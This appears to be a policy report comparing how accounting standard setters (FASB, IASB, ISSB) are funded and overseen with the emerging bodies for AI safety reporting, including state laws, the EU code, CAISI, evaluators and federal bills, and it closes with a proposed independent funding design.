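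Hohl also warned about the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. His office understands that firms in the American market use the board's auditing standards as a baseline. He said the two organizations that oversee it face "serious funding challenges given reliance on the profession for funding", which creates risks and strains the system. One of them is the Public Interest Oversight Board, which the EU had tried to get to find other funders by threatening to cap its grant.

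This conflict is more direct than the IASB's. Audit firms have to follow auditing standards themselves, and a stricter one can mean more work on every audit and more legal risk when something goes wrong. Accounting standards bind the firms' clients, so the firms' interest in them is mostly indirect. Hohl did not say that the firms had used their money to weaken a standard. He called for "stable, independent funding structures" but did not suggest who should pay instead. In the United States, Congress funded the PCAOB by charging companies, but no international body has the power to do that.

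### The five-year plan

In the first half of 2026, the trustees sought funding for both boards. In March the IFRS Foundation (2026) said it would ask the IASB's existing funders to adjust their contributions for inflation, and every other jurisdiction using the standards to start paying. For the ISSB, it wanted "transition funding" to follow the seed money. In June, at the trustees' meeting in Montreal, the IFRS Foundation (2026) welcomed Canada's decision to renew its support for the ISSB.

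In August the IFRS Foundation (2026) announced a five-year operating and financing plan with separate arrangements for the two boards. For the IASB, the foundation will continue to seek contributions from every jurisdiction that has adopted the standards. It will also ask capital market participants who benefit from the standards to contribute, and try to earn more from licenses. Until these sources bring in enough money, the IASB may draw on its reserves.

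The plan rests on a "principle of shared responsibility", meaning that those who benefit should help pay, but the principle can't force them to. Investors benefit most, and they gave FASB almost nothing when giving was voluntary. Companies and banks are more likely to give, so asking "market participants" for money could mainly bring in more from the companies that have to follow the standards. Stock exchanges might be a better source, because they gain from trustworthy accounts and several already contribute. But they also earn fees from listed companies and may not want to offend them.

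Using the reserves is sensible for a short time. They could cover the IASB's losses for many years at the 2025 rate, so the trustees may expect larger deficits before the new income arrives. The foundation announced no target for market contributions or licenses, which makes it hard to judge whether the plan is on schedule.

The ISSB is better off for now. The foundation said that new funding, together with existing agreements and earnings, gives it a path to pay for its priorities through 2031. The money comes from philanthropies, jurisdictions and others. The foundation will name the contributors in its 2026 annual report, so the public will not know who they are for several months. After 2031 the ISSB is supposed to move to a more durable model, which will probably depend on countries that use its standards. More than 45 jurisdictions were using them by August 2026, but the IASB's experience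 suggests that many will not pay.

The trustees also proposed changes to the foundation's constitution, according to XBRL International's *New IFRS Foundation strategy, refreshed leadership team* (2026). Each board would have between eight and 12 members, with two each from Asia-Oceania, Europe and the Americas and one from Africa. Issuing a standard would take a simple majority plus one, so on a board of ten it would need seven votes and four members could block it. This would make it harder for a faction to push a standard through, but companies that wanted to stop one would have fewer members to persuade. Comments closed on November 16, 2026, and the trustees had apparently not announced a final text by early December.

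New people will also carry out the plan. Barckow left at the end of June after a single five-year term. Bloomberg Law's *Global Accounting Board Chair Barckow to Leave After First Term* (2025) reports that the IASB would not say why he was leaving when the news came out. A spokesperson later told Lugo that board appointments are confidential. Barckow may have had an ordinary personal reason for leaving, but because the foundation has not given one, outsiders cannot rule out that an overseer or a funder wanted him gone.

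In August the IFRS Foundation (2026) named Sam Woods, formerly Britain's chief bank supervisor, to succeed him for five years from October 1. Steven Maijoor will become chairman of the trustees in January 2027, an appointment the Monitoring Board has approved. He leads bank supervision at the Dutch central bank and has chaired the committee that checks the boards' procedures. Laura Forzani, a former partner and chief operating officer of KPMG's British firm, became managing director in September.

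Woods and Maijoor know how to run large public bodies and should be credible when they ask governments for money. Their background also matters because bank supervisors and investors can disagree about how quickly banks should report losses. European governments pressed the IASB on this question in 2008. Woods has only one vote among the IASB's members, and nothing suggests he would put banks first, but the next banking crisis will test him. Forzani does not set standards, but she will oversee dealings with her former employer, which is a major funder.

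### Licenses, causes and host cities

Licensing already brings in £20.3 million, or 31% of the foundation's income. It is a fairly independent source of income, as publishing was for FASB, but it gives the foundation a reason to restrict free access to rules that many countries have made law. The investors, students and small companies who most need free access are also the least able to pay. Licenses include updates, so they are more valuable when the standards change often. There is no sign in the accounts that either board changes its standards for this reason.

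A large customer can also bargain over the price of its license, which an American company can't do with FASB's fee. The foundation could reduce this concern for the Big Four, which also donate, by using a standard price list and publishing what each firm pays for its license. It would lose some freedom to negotiate, but outsiders could check whether a firm's payments changed during a dispute over a standard.

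Philanthropies supplied 17% of the ISSB's income in 2025. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the IKEA Foundation each gave at least £1 million, and other donors included the Sequoia Climate Foundation and the ClimateWorks Foundation. These donors don't have to follow the standards, so they have no reason to weaken them to protect profits. But they might favor rules that serve an environmental aim better than they serve investors.

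Many of the grants last several years and pay out only when the foundation meets agreed conditions, which it does not publish in its accounts. In 2025 the ISSB decided to write requirements on nature-related risks and aimed to have a draft ready for a United Nations biodiversity conference in October 2026. It said its research had shown that investors needed the information. That may well be true, but timing the draft for an environmental conference makes it easier for critics such as Atkins to argue that the ISSB is promoting a cause. Publishing the grant conditions would help the foundation answer these critics, provided the conditions cover things like training and staff rather than the subjects of standards.

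Host governments mostly want offices, jobs and prestige. Outsiders can see these more easily than a favor written into a standard, and a government can get them without caring what the standard says. But in providing them, the foundation gives up some control over where its people work. The ISSB will open an office in Geneva in mid-2027 as its seat, with support from Swiss and Geneva authorities and private donors. Frankfurt, where its chairman has been based, will remain a hub for its work with the EU. Germany gave extra money in 2024 but not in 2025.

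The foundation can therefore attract new hosts, which limits what any one of them can demand. But moving is expensive, and a board that must find a new host every few years may choose its location for the money. China's position is more delicate because its finance ministry funds the foundation, supports the ISSB's Beijing office and has a seat on the Monitoring Board. The European Commission also has a seat and contributes a large sum. Both oversee the trustees while deciding how much to give the foundation, and the Monitoring Board's rules treat a continuing contribution as a qualification for membership rather than a conflict of interest.

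## Who writes and pays for AI safety reporting rules, from 2023 to 2026

AI safety reporting has no equivalent of FASB or the IASB. Developers decide most of what their safety reports contain. California, New York and the European Union now list subjects that a report must cover, and three proposals in Congress would give the US Commerce Department more control over what developers must show.

### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

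In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy describing which dangerous abilities it would test its models for and what safeguards it would add if it found them. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. When these developers release a model, they usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card.

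Each developer pays for its own framework and can rewrite it. Suppose two labs each try 1,000 times to get their own model to help with a cyberattack, and each model helps 30 times. One lab reports a failure rate of 3%. The other reports only that its model stayed below the lab's risk threshold, which is 5%. Both statements are true, but a reader can't tell that the models did equally well.

The developers also have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it, and their representatives govern it. It publishes guidance on testing and on safety frameworks, which members do not have to follow. The big audit firms dominated the first American accounting committee in much the same way, but the SEC's staff tended to enforce that committee's bulletins.

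SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also made voluntary promises to the White House. They signed an accord in September 2026 and agreed on deadlines in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls and should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

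Each of the six writes its own standards, unlike a company having its accounts audited. It doesn't need to have them in place until a month after it hires its auditor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates. He should recognize the problem, because he led the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when it reviewed FASB's fee every year.

In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits. They wrote that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

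### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The legislature wrote these requirements itself. The state's technology department can recommend changes to some of the law's definitions, but California has no standing body that writes detailed reporting rules. The attorney general enforces the law, and state taxpayers pay for that enforcement.

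The law leaves developers a lot of freedom. It requires a summary of results but doesn't prescribe a common measure, so both labs in the cyberattack example could probably comply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out the law, argues that what California does next also matters outside the state. New York has already followed California closely. The two states require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

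New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained that its obligations were broad and not specific enough. She had agreed on changes with the legislature and signed them on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

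Unlike California, New York is creating an office to run the system, inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, highlights the office's power to write rules. The office reports to the department's superintendent and may adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the law, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance publisher IRMI. It could therefore try to specify how labs must count and report failed safeguards without a new law. A developer that objected could argue in court that the rule went beyond the Act.

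Large frontier developers will pay for the office. They must file disclosure statements and pay "pro rata assessments to fund its operations", according to the Wikipedia article on the law, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Each developer therefore pays a proportionate share, as issuers do for FASB.

With so few developers, how the state measures their size greatly affects what each one pays. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and five developers have revenues of $30 billion, $15 billion, $9 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion. If the state divides the cost in proportion to revenue, the largest developer pays $3 million and the smallest pays $200,000. If it splits the cost equally, each pays $1.2 million.

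Either amount is tiny for a frontier developer, and the charge is compulsory. But in the revenue example, one company supplies half the office's income, so the office would have a serious problem if that company challenged its bill and stopped paying while a court decided.

New York's office will also do several jobs that separate bodies do in accounting. It will write rules, oversee compliance and receive reports of serious incidents, usually within 72 hours. From 2028 it will publish annual reports on AI safety. Combining these jobs could help the office write better rules, because it will see which reports omitted something important. But it could also make the office reluctant to admit that an incident exposed a gap in its own requirements.

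Congress could override both states' laws. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have moved regulation in this field from the states to the federal government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said it would "federalize" the California and New York laws and one from Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws.

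### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Independent experts led the drafting, about a thousand participants could comment, and the European Commission's AI Office organized the work at public expense.

Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model the chapter covers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

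The code asks for more detail than the American state laws. But the full model reports go to the AI Office, and developers need to publish only summaries, and only when managing risk requires it. The office can therefore compare two labs' tests even when the public can't. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. Accounting standard setters rarely face this problem because they write rules for public documents.

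The experts who drafted the code were not full-time members of a permanent board with its own budget. If the code needs changing, the AI Office will organize the revision. The office is part of the Commission, which has to deal with both governments that want strong European AI companies and governments that want strict rules.

### Public institutes and standards committees

Two government institutes test frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency in the Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's science department. Both depend mainly on voluntary access from developers, and neither can tell a developer what to put in a safety report. Developers sometimes describe the institutes' tests in their reports and adopt the institutes' methods, so the institutes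 influence reporting indirectly.

Taxpayers fund both, which protects them from the labs but not from budget cuts. Trahan's office put CAISI's appropriation at $15 million, just over a quarter of FASB's 2026 budget. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal government scale. CAISI also began as an administrative project, without a charter from Congress. A text that the House Science Committee (2026) took up in June would have established it by law within NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. Without such a law, a Commerce Secretary can reorganize it fairly easily, as one did in 2025 when the AI Safety Institute became CAISI.

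The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are private formal standards bodies. Their members are mostly national standards bodies, which pay fees and send experts to technical committees. ISO and many of its members also sell the standards. The experts' employers usually cover their time and travel, so a large technology company can send people to meetings for years, while a consumer group has to find funding first.

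These experts keep their regular jobs while they work on standards, as members of the Accounting Principles Board did, so a delegate may help write a requirement that costs his own employer money. National bodies try to balance their delegations and work by consensus. This makes it hard for one company to get its way, but several companies can easily slow a standard down.

So far these committees have not produced a detailed standard for frontier safety reports. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, covers how an organization manages its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC have been working mostly on standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices.

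### Evaluators and the labs' money

Developers, or evaluators they choose, run most of the tests in safety reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a body to fund and accredit evaluators, says that safety claims "rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. "Entirely" is a little too strong, because government institutes also test models. But the institutes need the developer's permission in most cases, so the developer still has a large say in who tests its model.

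Some evaluators refuse payment from AI companies. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models can work on long tasks without human help, says it has not taken any for its evaluations. But it has used free access to the companies' models and computing credits to run them. Without the credits, donors would have to cover these costs, and their money would go to the companies METR is testing.

Credits are less worrying than a fee because they don't pay anyone's salary. But a lab that dislikes an evaluator can still influence its work by offering fewer credits, allowing less time for testing or refusing access to an unreleased model. An evaluator with plenty of donations can buy its own computing time, but it still depends on the lab for access to unreleased models.

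The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, promotes independent audits of frontier AI developers and relies on philanthropy. Its donors have included current and former employees of AI companies, though not executives. Such donors may give because they worry about their employers' safety work, but many also own shares in those companies and could lose money if an audit went badly.

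FASB's members have to cut financial ties with their former employers, but AI evaluators have no common rule of this kind. Each organization decides whether its staff may hold shares in a lab or go to work for one after testing its models. The same small group of specialists moves between labs, institutes and evaluators, so readers would be unsure of an evaluator's motives under a weak rule, but a strict rule would make hiring harder.

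### Who would write the rules under the federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

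The original FRONTIER Act has the most relevant provisions on reporting. Obernolte introduced it in July with Trahan and four others, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and would require the Under Secretary to review them every year.

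The Under Secretary could also prescribe the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for developers' reports, which is close to what a reporting standard setter does. A rule under this power might require both labs in the cyberattack example to state the number of attempts and failures. The Under Secretary would have to propose each rule publicly and take comments.

The July text gives the Under Secretary little independence. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and the position appears only in the bill's definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates the office in a single line even though most of the bill depends on it. FASB at least divides its decisions among seven members.

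Developers could also lobby for a narrower law. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish a framework if, over three years, they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if computing gets cheaper and harmless models start to exceed them. But if a dangerous model turns out to need less computing than expected, only Congress can bring it under the law.

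Under the July text, developers would hire and could pay the people who check them. Each large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could otherwise have a financial interest in the other. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would continuously assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

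To get a license, a verifier would have to disclose its funding and show that it was independent of the AI industry, which would be difficult if a few AI companies supplied most of its income. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing, but a verifier that wanted to keep a client might still avoid looking closely for them.

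Trahan's revised version still relies on independent verifiers. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The lack of such standards is a serious gap in a safety law but would matter less in a reporting law. FASB, for example, tells companies how to measure profit and lets investors judge whether the profit is good enough.

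The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would again do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In a licensing system, the most important documents are those the developer sends to the regulator. The public report could become an afterthought unless the law also specifies what it must contain.

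The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before developers use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would have to publish more and report incidents. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Sara Jacobs argued in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, that at present "the companies write their own rules." She released the draft text with Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

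Government evaluators don't depend on fees from the labs, but they still need funding. In a critique of an earlier federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counted roughly five frontier labs and suggested that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new market for private assessors. If CAISI spent its entire $15 million appropriation on five labs, it would have $3 million for each, and it would be trying to hire people whom the labs can pay far more. To fund the testing, Congress would have to raise the appropriation substantially or charge the developers.

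The institute found another weakness in that blueprint, which would have let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline for testing it. Under such a rule, a budget cut would slow the regulator and let developers release untested models, so they would gain from a smaller CAISI in a way that companies don't gain from a smaller FASB.

Developers are also offering Congress their own draft bills. In October Politico published one that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic's advice is worth having because it knows far more about frontier models than most congressional staff do. But like the investment banks that proposed the goodwill rule to FASB, it has a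 stake in the rules as well as expertise.

### The bodies compared

The table sets these bodies beside FASB by the five points of leverage. The last row describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Body | Who funds it | Who decides its budget | Who appoints its people | Who can override it | Who can withdraw its authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | Issuers, and buyers of its publications | The FAF's trustees, with SEC review of the fee | The FAF's trustees, after consulting the SEC | The SEC and Congress | The SEC and Congress |
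| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies | Any developer can ignore it | Members can leave |
| California, under SB 53 | State taxpayers | Legislature and governor | No standing board | Legislature and Congress | Legislature and Congress |
| New York's office | Large frontier developers | State government | State government | Legislature and Congress | Legislature and Congress |
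| EU AI Office | EU taxpayers | European Parliament and member states | European Commission | Commission and EU lawmakers | EU lawmakers |
| CAISI | Federal taxpayers | Congress | Commerce Department | Any developer can ignore its advice | Commerce Department and Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Ministers and Parliament | Science department | Any developer can ignore its advice | Ministers |
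| ISO, CEN and CENELEC | National members, buyers of standards, delegates' employers | Members | National bodies choose the delegates | Governments can decline to use a standard | Governments and members |
| Commerce Under Secretary | Developers would pay auditors and verifiers; the office would need public money | Congress | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary and Congress | Congress |

New York's office has the funding model closest to FASB's, because the companies that must report will have to pay whether or not they like the rules. It can also write binding rules. But it has no trustees or board between it and the governor's administration, and it will depend on a few companies for its funding. A developer unhappy with a rule could complain directly to the governor, which is the kind of political pressure the Wheat group feared in 1972.

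The European arrangement also resembles FASB's in that outside experts led the writing of the code and a public authority gave it practical force, much as the SEC does when it recognizes FASB's standards. But Europe lacks a permanent group of experts, with secure terms and their own funding, who could refuse changes the Commission asked for.

ISO looks most like the IFRS Foundation. Both are private international bodies that earn money by selling standards, and countries can choose whether to use those standards. But ISO has no paid members like the IASB's and no equivalent of the Monitoring Board.

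## How an AI reporting standard setter could be funded and overseen without depending on the labs

FASB collected its fee from 8,706 companies in 2024, and none of them could have hurt it much by refusing to pay. An AI reporting standard setter that charged only frontier developers would have about five payers. Compulsory payment would help, but the standard setter would still rely on those few companies for its fees.

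### Five payers or thousands

Suppose the body needs $50 million a year, slightly less than FASB's 2026 budget. Five labs could share the cost, paying 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Or Congress could charge all listed companies in proportion to their market value, as it does for FASB, with the most valuable company paying 5%.

| | Five labs pay | All listed companies pay |
|---|---|---|
| Largest payer's bill | $15.0 million | $2.5 million |
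| Income left if it refuses a voluntary payment | $35.0 million | $47.5 million |
| Income delayed if it refuses a compulsory payment | $15.0 million | $2.5 million |
| How long a $50 million reserve covers the gap | 3 years and 4 months | 20 years |

If payment is voluntary and the largest lab leaves, the body must cut almost a third of its spending. If the second-largest lab also leaves, the body will have lost 55% of its income. If payment is compulsory, a lab that refuses to pay still owes the money, but it could contest the bill in court for years while the body tried to find $15 million a year elsewhere. By contrast, a listed company that withheld $2.5 million from an accounting standard setter would have almost no effect.

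The $47.5 million figure is theoretical, because thousands of companies would not volunteer to pay without a law.

The AI industry would still pay part of the wider levy. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company are among the most valuable listed companies, so they would owe some of the largest amounts. If the four made up 16% of total market value, they would pay $8 million between them. A lab that went public would become an issuer and start paying too. If all listed companies were together worth $60 trillion, a lab worth $1 trillion would owe about $830,000. Labs that stayed private would owe nothing unless Congress added them.

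Some experimental evidence supports paying from a common pool. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend 2026) describes a study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo and her co-authors. Auditors whom firms chose and paid systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. The researchers made these changes together, and they studied people who check compliance rather than people who write rules, but the results still support breaking the financial link between companies and those who oversee them.

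### Proposals borrowed from finance

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), an early proposal from researchers, argued that issuing more auditing standards could do harm because they would be inconsistent and people would ignore them. It proposed a permanent board to develop and update the standards.

Most of the 2026 proposals copy FINRA, the private regulator of brokers and dealers. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggested an organization that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Auditors would check each year whether a lab had followed its own safety framework, and later whether it met common standards, but their reports would be confidential. Google lists the PCAOB among its "industry-funded" models. This is misleading, because listed companies and brokers, not the audit firms that the PCAOB regulates, pay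 its fee.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar proposal in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He expected industry to provide most of the money. Labs would at first voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release, and passing its tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States. He wanted a board with an independent majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

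The Trump administration also considered a version that the SEC would have overseen, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Fortune (2026). The administration circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had lost momentum.

The labs then went ahead without the government. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

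In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Stavros Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, prefers accounting as a model. He wants a written standard for the labs, and auditors to verify that the labs meet it. He praises the IASB because its members gave up their ties to firms in 2001 and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. He is right about the members' jobs but leaves out the foundation's dependence on donors. An AI body with trustees like the IASB's but no compulsory levy would still depend on the labs.

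Two other proposals deal with this more directly. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes charging companies that provide computing power. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes that only neutral, non-industry funders pay for the standards, while labs pay for shared testing tools.

Independent funding is much more realistic if the standard setter doesn't test models. The body Hassabis proposes would test them, so it would need substantial industry money for computing power and expensive staff. Mark Thomas puts the annual cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million, so $50 million would hire 50 engineers and leave nothing for computing. A body that only decides what safety reports must contain can run on about as much as FASB.

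Nguyen and colleagues want no money from AI companies to influence the standards. This rule is stricter than it needs to be. Taken literally, it would rule out a levy based on companies' market value, since Google's parent company would pay part of it. But a company gains very little influence from a payment it can neither withhold nor increase.

### Where the money could come from

The table compares ten funding sources. The ratings are judgments based mainly on how accounting standard setters have been funded, not on a study of AI bodies.

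| Source | Who gains leverage | How payers could avoid it | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs, by revenue | The largest labs | Record AI revenue under another product | Fair, but with few payers |
| Labs, by training compute | Labs with the largest training runs | Train abroad or split up a run | Poor, as training varies each year |
| Cloud providers | A few large companies | Build private data centers | Fair |
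| Business users of AI | Trade associations | Dispute what counts as use | Good, but costly to collect |
| Insurers | Large insurers | Exclude AI from their policies | Poor while the market is young |
| All listed companies | The agency that sets the levy | Stay private | Very good |
| Appropriations | Congress and the White House | Not applicable | Poor, with a vote every year |
| Endowment | Donors, until they pay | Decline to give | Good, apart from market losses |
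| Philanthropy | Large donors | Decline to renew | Poor after the first grants |
| License sales | The largest buyers | Share copies | Doubtful with so few buyers |

A charge on the labs seems fairest because they create the need for the standards. Revenue is a reasonable measure of each lab's share if the company sells little besides AI, but a company that adds AI to its search engine and office software could argue for years over how much revenue to count. Training compute is easier to define, but if a lab trained a huge model one year and made small updates the next, its share might drop from 40% to 10%, and the others would have to make up the difference.

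Thomas's levy on computing would be about as concentrated among a few payers. He expects providers to pass the cost on to all their customers, which he says would dilute any one developer's leverage. But the providers would still get the invoices and do the lobbying. If the largest provider had 30% of the business, it would owe $15 million, the same as the largest lab in the earlier example. Google is both a provider and a lab, while Microsoft and Amazon have large stakes in labs. Thomas's more useful idea is to write a minimum and a maximum levy into the law, so an overseer can't cut the funding to nothing.

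Business users and insurers have better reasons to want good standards. A bank choosing between two models, or an insurer covering the damage they might cause, would benefit from being able to compare their failure rates. But so many companies use AI that a levy on users would need a long list of exceptions. A levy on all listed companies would reach many of the same businesses at little cost, because the PCAOB already sends them invoices.

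The best argument against that levy is fairness. Every listed company publishes accounts, but very few train frontier models, and a restaurant chain could ask why it should pay for standards on their safety reports. Securities dealers made a similar complaint about GASB's fee. But a company worth $300 million would pay only $250 a year. The restaurant chain might lobby to abolish the levy, but it would have no reason to care whether a lab must disclose its failed safeguards.

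Appropriations would remove the labs' leverage, but Congress could attach conditions every year. An endowment would be harder to interfere with. To provide $50 million a year at a 4% withdrawal rate, it would need $1.25 billion. Even the labs could provide that money if their gifts were irrevocable, because they would have nothing left to withhold. But before they paid, they would be in a strong position to negotiate the body's charter and choose its first trustees.

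Philanthropy could pay for the first few years, as seed funding did for the ISSB, as long as donors with shares in a lab don't choose the trustees. Licenses would bring in little. If 500 evaluators, insurers and law firms each paid $2,000, they would raise $1 million, or 2% of the budget. Charging the labs much more would make the standard setter depend on them again. The rules should also be free to read.

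Fines would be a bad source of funding because the body could earn more by finding more violations. The U.S. Code removes this incentive for the PCAOB by directing the fines it collects to scholarships for accounting students.

### What overseers should control

A levy needs a government overseer, and overseers tend to gain power over time. The Cato Institute (2026) describes this happening at FINRA, where the SEC increasingly determines the rules and reviews FINRA's decisions. It considers some of this oversight justified because FINRA can punish firms and exclude them from the market. A body that only writes reporting rules has less power over companies, so it needs less supervision.

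Recognizing such a body under written criteria gives it authority without putting it inside an agency. The SEC can change its terms for FASB without asking for public comment, so a law for AI should require comment and a published finding before an agency withdraws recognition. Thomas would build the agency around CAISI, the federal institute that tests models, because the SEC can't evaluate cyber or biological threats. CAISI's expertise would be useful even for reporting rules, since someone has to judge which details are too dangerous to publish.

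The people who choose the board need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than those for the FAF's trustees. Section 108 requires only a majority of trustees to be free of recent ties to audit firms, and in AI the larger conflict may be owning shares in a lab. Suppose a former lab researcher still has $4 million in company stock. A disclosure rule that lowered the company's value by 5% would cost her $200,000. A blind trust would not help if she knew it held the shares and it couldn't sell them. She should have to sell before taking office, even if she has to wait for the company to allow a sale.

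Thomas wants independent board members to outnumber industry members by two or three, but each independent candidate would also need majority support from the industry side. He argues that this requirement would produce members the industry respects. However, it would also let the labs reject anyone they expected to be demanding, which makes it a poor rule for a body meant to be independent of them.

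An international monitoring board could make it harder for one government to control appointments. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments, partly because allies may not accept an American industry-funded body as the source of international standards. But giving foreign officials a veto over who writes rules for American companies would face resistance in Congress and the courts. Those officials could instead comment publicly on candidates and decide whether to use the standards in their own countries.

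Letting an agency review the body's budget threatens its independence less than requiring the agency's approval, but only if the review has a deadline. The SEC's delay in reviewing FASB's budget in 2007 gave it leverage that the law had not clearly granted. An agency can prevent waste by limiting the total budget and requiring an annual audit, without approving salaries or projects.

### A full design

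None of these authors proposes the following design. Its separate funding for standards comes from Nguyen and colleagues, and its funding minimum and staggered terms come from Thomas. Most of the rest responds to problems at FASB, the PCAOB and the IFRS Foundation.

The body would decide what safety reports must contain. It would not test models, approve releases or punish anyone. Nine part-time trustees would serve single six-year terms, with three seats opening every two years. Investors, insurers, universities, consumer groups and state attorneys general would choose the first nine, some of whom would serve shorter terms. The trustees would then choose their successors from public nominations. The recognizing agency would have 30 days to comment on a candidate, and the trustees would publish its comments and their reply.

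The trustees would appoint seven full-time board members for single seven-year terms, so nobody could pressure members by threatening not to reappoint them. One seat would open each year. At most two members could have worked for a lab in the previous five years, and no trustee could have worked for one in the previous three. Neither board members nor trustees could own shares in a lab, or in a company with a large stake in one, except through diversified funds.

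Board members would also have to wait two years after leaving before working for a lab, and the body would pay them half their salary while they waited. At a salary of $500,000, this would cost about $500,000 a year, or 1% of the budget.

The board could issue a standard with four votes, cast in public after a public comment period. The agency would then have 90 days to accept or reject the standard, with published reasons, but could not edit it. The agency could also ask the board to take up a subject and, if the board failed to act, write its own rule through the ordinary public process. Labs would publish test results in a common form, except for details that could help an attacker, which they would give to the agency instead.

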